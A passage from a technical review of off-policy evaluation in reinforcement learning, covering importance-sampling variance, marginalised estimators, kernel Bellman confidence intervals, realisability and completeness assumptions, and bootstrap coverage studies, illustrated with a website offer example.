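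The website example shows why this is easier. If the site shows A with probability 1/2 + ε, the weight is a product of factors 1 + 2ε and 1 − 2ε. For very small ε, this product is close to 1 + 2ε × (number of As − number of Bs). The term multiplying ε is a sum whose variance, 4H, grows linearly with the horizon. The site can use the method to find which direction to move in, but not to guarantee the value of a policy that is far from the current one.

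### When the growth comes from the estimator

Jiang and Xie give a simple example in which the data contain plenty of information that importance sampling doesn't use. The system has one state and two actions, and the behaviour policy chooses between them at random. A moderately large data set should be enough to evaluate any policy, because it shows the reward for each action. But if the policy being evaluated always chooses the same action, the variance of the importance-weighted estimate still grows exponentially with trajectory length, because the estimate gives weight only to trajectories that contain that action at every step.

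On the website, the corresponding assumption is that the chance of a click depends only on the offer shown at that visit. The evaluator can then ignore which trajectory each visit came from, calculate the click rates for A and B separately, and average them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With 20 visits per trajectory and a click probability of 1/2, the variance of this pooled estimate is about 0.017/n, compared with 1.1/n for the doubly robust estimate with a perfect model and 0.0125/n for running the target policy itself. At 50 visits, the pooled estimate's variance falls to 0.007/n because each trajectory contains more visits. The whole improvement comes from assuming that earlier offers don't affect later clicks, which Theocharous and colleagues doubted when they chose to treat all of a person's visits as one unit.

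## Using observed states to avoid exponential growth

The pooled estimate for the website assumed that earlier offers do not affect later clicks. It is often enough to make the weaker assumption that the recorded states have the Markov property. Two visitors in the same state at the same visit then have the same prospects, whatever offers they saw earlier, so the evaluator can pool their records.

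*Marginalised importance sampling* does this by weighting states instead of whole trajectories. Let d_t^π(s) be the probability that a visitor is in state s at step t under the target policy, and d_t^β(s) the same probability under the behaviour policy. A reward at step t gets the weight d_t^π(s)/d_t^β(s), multiplied by the action ratio for that step alone. Liu and colleagues prove that this weight is the average of the ordinary per-decision weights over all trajectories that reach the same state and take the same action. On the website, the first 19 offers alone can produce weights from 0.00000003 to 7,600. Averaging removes the spread within each state and leaves only the differences between states.

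### The recursive estimator

Nobody knows d_t^π(s) in advance, because it depends on how visitors respond to the new policy. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) estimates it one step at a time. The action ratio of trajectory i at step t is ρ_{i,t}, and the number of trajectories in state s at that step is n_{s,t}.

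1. Count the share of trajectories that start in each state. The policy has not acted yet, so this share estimates d_1 for both policies.
2. For each state s, estimate how often the target policy would lead from s to each next state s′, by adding up the action ratios of the trajectories that made this move:
$$\hat P_t(s'\mid s)=\frac{1}{n_{s,t}}\sum_{i:\,s_{i,t}=s,\ s_{i,t+1}=s'}\rho_{i,t}.$$
3. Move the estimated distribution forward one step:
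$$\hat d^{\,\pi}_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s \hat P_t(s'\mid s)\,\hat d^{\,\pi}_t(s).$$
4. Estimate the target policy's average reward in each state:
$$\hat r_t(s)=\frac{1}{n_{s,t}}\sum_{i:\,s_{i,t}=s}\rho_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}.$$
5. Repeat to the end of the horizon, then add up the rewards:
$$\hat v=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_s \hat d^{\,\pi}_t(s)\,\hat r_t(s).$$

Suppose the site records whether each visitor is subscribed to its newsletter, and nobody is subscribed at first. Of 1,000 visitors, 500 see A on the first visit and 500 see B. By the second visit, 300 of the A group and 100 of the B group have subscribed, which is 40% of all visitors. Under the target policy, the estimated share of subscribers is (300 × 1.6 + 100 × 0.4)/1,000, or 52%. The state ratio is therefore 0.52/0.40 = 1.3 for subscribers and 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 for everyone else.

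On the second visit, half of each group sees each offer. Among the 400 subscribers, 100 click on A and 40 click on B, so their average reward under the target policy is (100 × 1.6 + 40 × 0.4)/400 = 0.44. Among the other 600 visitors, 60 click on A and 30 click on B, so their average is 0.18. The estimate for the second visit is 0.52 × 0.44 + 0.48 × 0.18, or about 0.315 clicks per visitor. The largest weight on any click is 1.3 × 1.6 = 2.08. At the 20th visit, each weight is still one state ratio times one action ratio.

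### The finite-sample error

Xie and colleagues proved the first error bound for off-policy evaluation that grows only polynomially with the horizon. It uses these quantities:

- R is the largest expected reward at a single step, with rewards never negative on average.
- σ² is the largest variance of a single reward, given the state, the action and the next state.
- τ_a is the largest action ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s).
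- τ_s is the largest state ratio d_t^π(s)/d_t^β(s) at any step.

With V(s) for the return that the target policy can expect from state s onwards, the main part of the mean squared error is

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\left(\frac{d_t^\pi(s_t)}{d_t^\beta(s_t)}\right)^{2}\mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(\rho_t\,(r_t+V(s_{t+1}))\,\big|\,s_t\big)\right],$$

plus the variance that comes from different starting states. The theorem multiplies this by a factor that approaches 1 as n grows, and adds a remainder that shrinks as 1/n². It applies to an estimate that the evaluator has clipped to the range of possible returns. The simplified form is

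$$\text{mean squared error}\;\le\;\frac{4}{n}\,\tau_a\tau_s\left(H\sigma^2+H^3R^2\right).$$

Both forms require enough data to visit every relevant state many times:

$$n>\max\left\{\frac{16\ln n}{\min_{t,s} d_t^\beta(s)},\ \frac{4H\tau_a\tau_s}{\min_{t,s}\max\{d_t^\pi(s),\,d_t^\beta(s)\}}\right\}.$$

Suppose the offers affect clicks but not which state a visitor is in. Then τ_s = 1, while τ_a is 1.6 as before. Scaling the return to lie between 0 and 1 makes R = 1/H, and without reward noise the bound becomes 6.4H/n. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 then requires 6.4H/0.0025 = 2,560·H trajectories, or 51,200 for H = 20 visits. Including the noise from random clicks would add less than 0.1% to this number.

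If the rarest state holds 1% of visitors, the minimum-n condition requires about 15,400 trajectories at 20 visits, so 51,200 is enough. If the rarest state holds 0.1%, the minimum rises to about 195,000 and the theorem does not cover a data set of 51,200.

The 0.05 here is an average error over repeated data sets, not a 95% bound. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared error gives an error of at most 0.05 with probability 95%, but requires 20 times as much data, or about 1.02 million trajectories. This is only slightly fewer than the 1.1 million that logarithmic smoothing needed at 20 visits with no assumption about states. The advantage is clear at longer horizons. At 50 visits, the marginalised estimate needs about 2.6 million trajectories, while logarithmic smoothing needs about 11 billion.

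The simplified bound is also loose. With a single state and a click probability of 1/2, the main term at 20 visits is 0.66/n, which would give a root-mean-square error of 0.05 with only 265 trajectories. The full theorem, with its correction factor and remainder, requires about 3,000 for the same error. The main term also contains V, which the evaluator is trying to estimate.

The error stays polynomial even though step 3 feeds each estimate into the next. Xie and colleagues note that allowing for a fixed error at every step would make the total "snowball" exponentially. They avoid this by working backwards from the last step and separating out the variance that each step adds. The variance of each estimated state share then grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

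The proof must also handle states missing from the data, which bias every later step. Xie and colleagues analyse an imaginary estimator that uses the true transition probabilities wherever a state has too few visits. It is unbiased, and with enough data it almost always equals the real estimator.

### Removing another factor of the horizon

The bound is still larger than the Cramér–Rao limit of Jiang and Li by up to a factor of H. The single-state website shows the source of this gap. Suppose the coin happens to show A to 520 of 1,000 visitors. The average action ratio is then (520 × 1.6 + 480 × 0.4)/1,000 = 1.024, so step 2 estimates that 102.4% of visitors continue to the next visit, and the extra 2.4% inflates the estimate of every later reward.

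Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this for problems with finitely many states and actions. They estimate the next state and the reward separately for each action, then average over actions using the target policy's known probabilities. Getting more As than expected by chance no longer matters, because it only makes the estimates for A slightly more precise than those for B. As n grows, the method's error matches the Cramér–Rao limit exactly.

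The table compares the variance of several estimators on the website, for a single state and a click probability of 1/2. The values are for large n and have to be divided by n.

| Visits | Per-decision | Doubly robust, perfect model | Xie and colleagues | Yin and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 13,600 | 1,800 | 1.6 | 0.007 |

In general, once every state–action pair has enough visits, the mean squared error of Yin and Wang's estimator is at most a constant times τ_aτ_sH²R²/n. On the 0-to-1 scale, R is 1/H, so the horizon drops out of this bound. The number of visits needed still grows in proportion to H.

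Their method also works when nobody recorded the behaviour policy's probabilities, because it doesn't use them. When the target policy itself collected the data, the method can improve on the plain average of returns, because it replaces the observed share of each action with the known probability.

They also proved a high-probability bound. The terms of their estimate depend on one another, so the usual concentration inequalities don't apply directly. They therefore divided the trajectories into groups, computed an estimate from each group and averaged these independent estimates. With S states and A actions, the error on the 0-to-1 scale is then of order √(SA/n) with probability 1 − δ, if the behaviour policy visits all state–action pairs about equally often. A version that holds for every deterministic policy at once has an error of order √(HS²A/n). That version would let an evaluator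 choose the best policy and evaluate it on the same data. But both results omit constants and logarithmic factors, so a site operator can't use either to calculate a number to compare with a baseline.

The method requires data in which each action is taken many times in each state, which is impossible if the action is a continuous drug dose. Xie and colleagues conjectured that the extra factor of H is unavoidable in that case, and Yin and Wang left the question open.

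### When weighting by state goes wrong

The bounds depend on τ_s, a property of the environment that can itself grow exponentially. In the problem of Guo and colleagues, where only an unbroken run of first actions earns a reward, the state only has to record whether the run is still unbroken. If the behaviour policy chooses actions by coin flip, the run has a 1 in 524,288 chance of being unbroken at the start of step 20, whereas under the target policy it is certain to be. Pooling by state can't help if the behaviour policy hardly ever reaches the states that matter.

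The state must also be complete. Suppose visitors who saw A first click on the second visit with probability 0.5, and those who saw B first click with probability 0.1, but the recorded state doesn't distinguish the two groups. Pooling all second visits gives a click rate of 0.3. The true rate under the target policy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and collecting more data doesn't remove the error. Trajectory weights would give the correct rate because they depend on the first offer.

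Including the whole history in the state removes this bias but brings back the exponential limit for history-dependent problems. If no two trajectories share a state, each n_{s,t} is 1, and step 2 multiplies the action ratios together, which gives exactly the per-decision estimate. States therefore have to be complete but still coarse enough to recur, and it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether any such description exists. Xie and colleagues offer a partial remedy when the full state is observed only at some steps. The evaluator multiplies the ratios between one fully observed state and the next, so the exponential growth depends on the length of the gap instead of H.

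The ratios should also be specific to each step. Some earlier methods instead use a single ratio for each policy's long-run average behaviour. Xie and colleagues tested such a method in a simulated environment that never settled into that average during the recorded period, and found that the method didn't improve as n grew.

Even with complete states and exact ratios, marginalising can increase the variance when the horizon is short. Liu and colleagues calculated the exact variances for three two-step problems, of which the first is the one that already showed per-decision weighting doing worse than whole-trajectory weighting:

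| Problem | Whole-trajectory | Per-decision | Exact state–action ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.200 |
| Second | 0.542 | 0.453 | 0.520 |
| Third | 0.230 | 0.269 | 0.320 |

In the third problem, each supposed refinement makes the estimate worse. The website's two policies can produce the same effect. Suppose every visitor is in the same state at the second visit, and the rewards are as follows:

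| Offers shown | First reward | Second reward | Per-decision value | Marginalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| A, B | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B, A | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| B, B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The per-decision method gets the true value, 0.20, from any single record. Its weight for the second reward includes the ratio for the first offer, and this offsets the variation in the first reward. Marginalising drops that ratio because the first offer has no effect on the second visit, and the offset disappears. In Liu and colleagues' terms, averaging the weights reduces the variance of each step's contribution, but the variance of the total also depends on the covariances between steps. (Yin and Wang's method would recover 0.20 here as soon as the data contained both offers at both visits.)

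Over long horizons, the covariances matter much less than the exponential growth. Liu and colleagues show that if the state and action ratios stay below fixed limits, the variance with exact ratios is at most of order H² on the original reward scale, or a constant when returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With estimated ratios whose mean squared error is ε, the error is at most of order H²(1 + ε).

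### Confidence intervals from the Bellman equation

The results for marginalised estimates describe how fast the error shrinks. Other work, on discounted returns with a discount factor γ below 1, produces intervals that an evaluator can calculate without trajectory weights. A fixed-horizon problem fits the same framework if the state includes the step number.

The central object is the *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the return that the target policy can expect after taking action a in state s. Averaging Q over the starting states and the target policy's first actions gives v(π). The Q-function is the only solution of the *Bellman equation*,

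$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\big|\,s,a\big],$$

where s′ is the next state and the target policy chooses a′. For a candidate function q, each recorded transition i has a *residual*,

$$e_i(q)=q(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma\,q(s'_i,a'_i).$$

The evaluator draws a′ from the target policy, so the calculation doesn't involve the behaviour policy. If q is the true Q-function, the residual averages zero for every state and action. Choosing the candidate with the smallest average squared residual doesn't work, because squaring counts randomness in the outcome as error in q. For example, if a visit yields a click half the time and nothing afterwards, the correct prediction is 0.5, but its residual is always 0.5 or −0.5, so its squared residual is always 0.25.

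Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, avoid this by multiplying the residuals of *different* transitions. With m recorded transitions, the statistic is

$$L(q)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}e_i(q)\,k(x_i,x_j)\,e_j(q)},$$

where x_i is the state–action pair of transition i. The *kernel* k measures similarity, and is close to 1 for similar pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. If q is too high in some region, similar pairs have residuals of the same sign, their products are positive, and L(q) is large. For the true Q-function, the signs are random and the products mostly cancel. (They work with the square of this statistic, which leads to the same method.)

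The next step is to find a threshold that the true Q-function will probably not exceed. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L(Q)\le \varepsilon_m=\sqrt{\frac{2c\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where c is the largest possible value of a squared residual times the kernel. The transitions don't have to be independent. It is enough that each reward and next state follow the environment's usual probabilities, given the current state and action, so the records can come from unknown policies that changed along the way. It also means that m counts transitions, and 10,000 trajectories of 20 visits provide 200,000 of them.

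If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the kernel is at most 1, c is at most 1. At δ = 0.05 and 10,000 transitions, the 2021 threshold is 0.027, compared with about 0.20 for the 2020 version. The relative gap widens with more data because the 2020 threshold shrinks only as the fourth root of m, so halving it takes 16 times as many transitions.

Given the threshold ε_m, the evaluator chooses a class of candidate Q-functions and keeps every q in it with L(q) ≤ ε_m. The lowest value these functions give the target policy is the lower confidence bound, and the highest is the upper bound. Feng and colleagues call this the primal bound. If the calculation stops before it finds the true minimum, the reported lower bound is too high and the guarantee fails.

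The *dual* form of the bound removes this danger. For any weighting function ω,

$$v(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\omega(x_i)\,r_i\;-\;I(\omega)\;-\;\varepsilon_m\lVert\omega\rVert.$$

The first term is a marginalised importance-sampling estimate with ω as the weights. I(ω) is the gap between the weighted data and the target policy's actual pattern of visits, measured using the candidate Q-functions. ‖ω‖ measures the size and roughness of ω. A poor choice of ω widens the bound but can't invalidate it, so the evaluator can use a quick approximate search. Mismatch between the policies still widens the bound, because ω has to be large in states that the target policy often visits but that are rare in the data, and the last term grows with ω.

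In experiments on two control tasks and a simulator of diabetes treatment, the 2021 intervals were much narrower than intervals from trajectory weights and always contained the true value. They were also more conservative than promised, with a failure rate close to zero even when δ was large. A bootstrap of fitted Q-functions gave narrower intervals but missed the true value far more often than the permitted 10%, and missed it in every trial in one environment.

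### The assumption that replaces the weights

The guarantee holds only if the class of candidates contains the true Q-function, a condition called *realisability*. Methods that weight trajectories don't need this condition. The class can't include every function, because with continuous states some functions fit every recorded transition as well as the true Q-function does but can give the starting states any value. The interval would then be infinite. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bound depends on a model assumption that nobody can check.

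Data can sometimes refute the assumption. If no function in the class meets the threshold, the evaluator can reject the class, with at most a δ probability of rejecting it wrongly. But a class that passes may still lack the true function. In the 2020 paper by Feng and colleagues, describing the Q-function with fewer features made the interval tighter, because fewer candidates remained, but it also made it more likely that the true function was not among them. An evaluator who tunes the class until the interval is narrow enough to justify deployment therefore weakens the guarantee in a way that the interval doesn't reveal.

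Other methods fit a single Q-function by regression and need a stronger condition. *Fitted Q-evaluation* starts at the last step and predicts the reward from the state and action. It then moves back one step and predicts the reward plus the predicted remaining return, and so on to the start. *Bellman completeness* requires that applying this backward step to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. Without it, each regression may have a target that the class can't represent, and the errors can multiply from step to step. Adding functions to a class preserves realisability but can destroy completeness, because the class must also contain the target that each new function produces.

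In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025, revised 2026) show how far the condition can be weakened. They assume good coverage throughout, meaning that no policy visits any state–action pair more than C times as often as the behaviour policy does. The third row of the table is their result, and the other rows come from earlier work they cite.

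| What the class must contain | Data needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The target policy's Q-function only | Exponential in the horizon |
| Every policy's Q-function, any class | Grows with the number of states, or exponentially |
| Every policy's Q-function, linear class | Polynomial, with whole trajectories and a known behaviour policy |
| Every function moved back a step (Bellman completeness) | Polynomial, even from separate transitions |

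The first row is a warning for anyone who fits a flexible Q-function and hopes that it is close to the truth. Good coverage and a class that contains the right answer don't guarantee that any method can find the value with a reasonable amount of data. (This does not contradict the intervals above, which are always valid under realisability but may be very wide.)

The polynomial in the third row is also far from practical. With d features, Tkachuk and colleagues need on the order of C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories for an error of ε when each reward is at most 1. For 20 visits, 10 features, C = 2 and an error of 5% of the maximum return, that is about 40 trillion trajectories before constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 88 billion for Hoeffding's inequality with full trajectory weights. Taken at face value, the polynomial method would need less data than logarithmic smoothing only beyond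 about 100 visits. The theorem establishes which problems are solvable in principle, but it is not a rule for choosing a sample size.

### Fitting the ratio instead of the value

*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, by van der Laan and Kallus (2026), moves the assumption from the Q-function to the weights. The *occupancy ratio* of a state–action pair is its discounted visit frequency under the target policy divided by its frequency in the data. The evaluator starts with a guess for this ratio and updates it in rounds. In each round, the evaluator weights the data by the current ratio, moves the weighted data forward one step under the target policy, and mixes the result with the target policy's starting distribution in the proportions γ and 1 − γ. The evaluator then fits a new ratio to this mixture.

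Each exact round multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ratio by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, 45 rounds remove about 90% of the initial error. The fitting step measures distance by the same divergence, so it doesn't undo the progress. Fitted Q-evaluation needs completeness because its Bellman step is stable when errors are weighted by the target policy's visits, but its regression weights them by the data. The ratio method only needs a class that contains the true ratio or something close to it. For finite data, van der Laan and Kallus also bound the error by a term that depends on how complex the class of ratios is.

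A variant handles missing support by counting only the reward the target policy earns before it first reaches a state–action pair that the data don't cover. If rewards are never negative, this amount can't exceed the policy's true value, so missing data make the result more conservative, as they do with trajectory weights. The evaluator still has to estimate this amount and learn from data which pairs count as covered, so the estimate is not itself a lower confidence bound. The share of the target policy's visits that come before this cutoff also measures how much of the policy the data can assess.

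### A few long trajectories

A method that treats each trajectory as one observation gets little information from ten patients, however long their records are. Even if the target policy itself had produced the data, Hoeffding's width for ten trajectories would be 0.39. Pooling transitions can give a narrower interval if a long record keeps returning to a representative mix of states. Without that condition, the data might be the same transition repeated thousands of times, and Feng and colleagues point out that no valid interval could then shrink to zero.

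*Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), gives an error bound that is small if either the number of trajectories or their length is large. The method is meant for data with more variables per state than trajectories or time points. It assumes that the Q-function is a sum of smooth curves, one for each state variable, and that only a few variables matter. The error then grows only with the logarithm of the total number of variables, so going from 100 to 10,000 variables doubles the logarithm.

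This approach requires a more specific assumption about the Q-function, that it is a sum of separate curves with no interactions between state variables. If a drug's long-run benefit depends on the combination of a patient's age and kidney function, the true Q-function lies outside this class, and longer records would make the estimate more stable but not correct.

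## Simulations in which the true value is known

A theorem limits how often a bound can fail, and a simulation can measure how often it actually fails and how loose it is. The experimenter writes the environment as a computer program, records trajectories under the behaviour policy and calculates the bound from them. Running the target policy many times in the same program then gives its true value, or a very close approximation. The gap between the bound and the true value shows how loose the bound is. Repeating the experiment with fresh data gives the *coverage rate*, the share of data sets for which the bound is correct.

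A simulation can't show whether real data meet the assumptions behind a bound. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly, the trajectories are independent and the environment never changes. Failure under these favourable conditions is strong evidence against a method, but success doesn't show how the method would perform on a live website or in a hospital.

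### Four exact bounds on mountain car

Thomas and colleagues compared the four older exact bounds on the 20-step version of mountain car. The behaviour policy was mediocre, and the target policy was an adjusted version of it. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191 over 100,000 trajectories. Thomas and colleagues give no separate true value for this test, so that average has to stand in for it.

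| Bound | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are useless because they depend on b, the largest possible importance-weighted return. Solving for b from either bound gives about 1.5 billion, slightly below the 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, that Thomas and colleagues state. The discrepancy hardly matters, because raising the largest ratio at each of the 20 steps from 2.88 to 2.95 is enough to produce it.

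With 100,000 trajectories, Anderson's bound replaces the largest 0.43% of the values with zeros, which lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055. About 430 trajectories therefore supply 71% of the estimate. The truncated bound caps these values at around 100 instead of discarding them, so it keeps most of their contribution.

The truncated bound's width is 0.037. If the target policy had collected the data, Hoeffding's inequality would have given the same width with about 1,100 trajectories, so the truncated bound needs about 90 recorded trajectories for each on-policy one.

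### The advertising simulator

The second test used the advertising simulator introduced earlier, which describes each visitor by 31 numbers. Thomas and colleagues ran each policy for a million simulated visitors to find its true value. The values were about 0.0765 clicks per visitor for the old policy and 0.086 for the new one.

With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the truncated bound was 0.077, just above the old policy's value. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. The gap to the true value fell from 0.009 to 0.0057, a factor of 1.58. If the width is proportional to 1/√n, the gap should fall by a factor of √2.5, which is also 1.58. The match is partly luck, because each true value was estimated from a million visitors and is known only to within about 0.0006. At the same rate, the bound would reach the midpoint between the two policies' values with about 7 million trajectories.

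The truncated bound needed 2 million trajectories from the old policy to show an improvement. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 6.6 million, even from the new policy itself, for its width to equal the difference between the policies. It never gave a bound above −22 on the old policy's data.

At 2 million, the bound exceeds the old policy's value by only 0.0005. The standard deviation of the bound between repeated trials was as high as 0.002 at some sample sizes, so another data set of the same size might have failed the test. Thomas and colleagues also note that such a small guaranteed gain might not be worth the cost of switching policies.

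They then deployed the new policy in the simulator, collected another million trajectories and recalculated the bound from all 6 million. The paper gives the result as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081. Another million trajectories from the old policy would have given about 0.0808, so the on-policy data have no visible advantage at this level of rounding.

### How often strict and approximate bounds fail

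Thomas and colleagues' policy-improvement paper reports coverage rates, which neither test measured, for three 95% lower bounds: the truncated bound, Student's t and the BCa bootstrap. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and has a known mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. A correct 95% lower bound may exceed the true mean in up to 5% of trials.

The truncated bound was never wrong in these simulations. Student's t was too cautious in small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa's stayed near 5% at every size. The formula for the truncated bound explains most of its caution. Its variance term alone equals 2.7 standard errors, versus about 1.6 for Student's t. A normally distributed average misses by more than 2.7 standard errors in a given direction only about 0.3% of the time, and the term containing the threshold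 widens the bound further. The extra width protects against distributions much worse than this one.

The gamma distribution's upper tail is similar to that of importance-weighted returns, as Thomas and colleagues say, but only for short trajectories. The gamma distribution's skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry that is zero for a symmetric distribution, is 1.4. In the website example, the skewness of the importance weights is 1.9 for three visits and about 227 for 20. BCa's good result is therefore little evidence of how it performs on long trajectories.

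The same paper tested all three bounds inside an algorithm that searches for a better policy and then checks it on separate data. With the truncated bound, the algorithm needed 900 mountain-car trajectories to find an improvement it could guarantee. Cross-validation reduced this to 400 by limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. Both numbers are far below the 100,000 trajectories of the earlier test because the algorithm can choose a candidate that is predicted to pass, whereas the earlier target policy was fixed.

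With BCa, as few as 50 trajectories were enough. This result comes from a version of the algorithm that repeatedly deploys its latest policy and collects more data. This version also reuses test data that have already influenced the choice of later candidates, so its guarantee is approximate whichever bound it uses. Thomas and colleagues argue that the effect of this reuse is small compared with how conservative the truncated bound is.

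The algorithm never approved a worse policy in a small grid world or in the advertising simulator. On mountain car, it approved one less than 0.6% of the time with every bound, below the allowed 5%. These low rates are weaker evidence for BCa and Student's t than they seem, because a wrong approval requires a candidate worse than the baseline, and an algorithm that searches for improvements may rarely propose one.

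### Resampling fitted models

The bootstrap can also measure the uncertainty of estimates that rely on a fitted model. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, resampled the trajectories 2,000 times and built a model of the environment from each resample. They simulated the target policy in each model and used the low end of the resulting values as the lower bound. Their second method combined the bootstrap with Thomas and Brunskill's weighted version of the doubly robust estimator.

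On a 100-step mountain-car task, both methods gave higher lower bounds than bootstraps of importance-sampling estimates, and their error rates over 400 trials were well below 5%. One reason is that when the data contain no example of an action in some state, the models leave the car where it is, which lowers the estimated value. With only two trajectories, however, every method's error rate could exceed the permitted 5%.

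A wrong model causes an error that more data can't remove. In a second task, an agent had to move around cliffs, and its motion followed linear equations. Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted a model that included the squares and cubes of each variable but not the variable itself. The resulting bound settled well below the true value. An error in this direction is safe, but they warn that a different wrong model could just as easily put the bound above the true value. The bootstrap can't detect the problem, because the model fitted to each resample is wrong in the same way.

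*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) measured the coverage of two-sided bootstrap intervals on Frozen Lake, a grid world with slippery movement. The behaviour policy was the target policy with a 20% chance of a random action. Over 200 data sets, coverage approached the intended level as the amount of data increased, but fell far below it with fewer than 50 episodes. Resampling too little data can make the interval too narrow. With a single record, for example, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width.

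Their remedy is to add two copies of every transition to the data, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower reward. With a shift of a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation, coverage in small samples rose to slightly above the intended level. The shift raises the overall variance of the rewards by only about 4%, but it also adds variation in states where the few recorded rewards happen to be the same. Kostrikov and Nachum chose a size that worked in their environments, where they could compare the intervals with the true value. The size is harder to choose with real records, because an evaluator can't make that comparison.

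They also proved that the bootstrap becomes accurate as data accumulate, provided every state and action that the target policy visits has at least some minimum probability in the data. This condition is almost never met when states are continuous. On three simulated robot tasks, intervals from fitted Q-evaluation were sometimes badly wrong unless the fitting procedure penalised large coefficients. A similar penalty in the model-based method biased some intervals so much that they missed the true value.

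### Whole episodes or separate transitions

Kostrikov and Nachum resampled individual transitions. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, argued for resampling whole episodes instead, because transitions within an episode depend on one another. In a grid world with a cliff, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling transitions gave an irregular and incorrect one.

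Hao and colleagues' 90% intervals were much narrower than those from the strict 2015 bound and almost as narrow as those calculated from the true distribution of errors, even when the target policy had collected the data. Part of the advantage comes from a better estimator. With 10 episodes, the intervals still covered the true value too rarely, and Hao and colleagues recommend the method only for more than 50 episodes.

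*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that 50 may be too few. Its method estimates a model of the environment once and uses it to generate complete new data sets, which can combine fragments of different episodes. The study compared this method with resampling episodes and resampling transitions in a similar cliff world, where each move has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −50. The table gives the coverage rate and average width of 95% intervals when a different policy collected the data.

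| Trajectories | Resampled episodes | Resampled transitions | Generated from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| 100 | 99%, 67 | 100%, 264 | 86%, 96 |
| 200 | 94%, 5.6 | 90%, 5.5 | 88%, 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, 2.5 | 95%, 2.5 | 94%, 2.5 |

Each coverage rate comes from 100 repetitions, so a method with true coverage of 95% would usually have a measured rate between 91% and 99%. The 72% and 86% are too low to be due to chance. The 88% probably is too, but most of the other differences could be due to chance. Resampling transitions gave intervals that were too wide in small samples, but this disadvantage disappeared by 500 trajectories.

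With 50 trajectories, the model-based interval was on average wider than the penalty for 13 falls, yet it missed the true value 28% of the time. This is probably because some data sets produced very wide intervals while others produced narrow ones that excluded the true value. An evaluator would see only one interval and might not realise that anything was wrong.

Large importance weights were probably not the cause. Wang and colleagues describe the behaviour policy as 0.1-greedy, which normally means that it takes a random action 10% of the time and the best action otherwise. If this were its only difference from the target policy, the largest ratio at any step would be about 1.08. But a small data set can include a rarely visited state where the agent happened to take only random actions, so there is no record of the target policy's action there. This couldn't happen when the target policy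 itself collected 50 trajectories, and the same method then covered the true value 94% of the time with an average width of 10.

The method did better in a simpler test with two states and 10 steps, where the mean squared weight is at most about 9. Its intervals covered the true value 89% of the time with 50 trajectories and 93% with 100, and were 28% and 11% narrower, respectively, than those from resampled episodes.

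### What heavy weights do to approximate bounds

For methods that rely on importance weights, coverage tends to worsen as the weights become more uneven. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies single decisions about which candidates should receive a limited resource. Its 95% bootstrap intervals for importance sampling had close to the intended coverage where a diagnostic check classified the weights as safe, but coverage fell to 89% in the cases flagged as fragile. Intervals from a fitted outcome model alone, which don't use weights, also fell short, covering the true value only 87% to 91% of the time.

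Intervals can also fail because the estimate is biased. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) compares the ordinary weighted estimate with one that shares information between similar cases. For both, the coverage of bootstrap intervals depended strongly on the accuracy of the estimate, because an interval around a biased estimate is also off-centre. The estimate that shares information was often more accurate, but under difficult conditions its coverage fell faster than its accuracy. A method that reduces variance by accepting some bias can therefore have a smaller average error but a less reliable interval.

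These studies measured two-sided intervals, which also fail when the true value lies above the interval. A deployment decision usually needs only the lower bound, and heavy weights affect the two sides differently. In the earlier example with 50 visits and a true value of 1, most data sets lack the largest weights and give an estimate of about 0.29, with a calculated standard error of about 0.11. A two-sided 95% interval from Student's t then runs from about 0.07 to 0.51 and misses the true value. The one-sided lower bound is about 0.11, which is correct but far too low to justify deployment.

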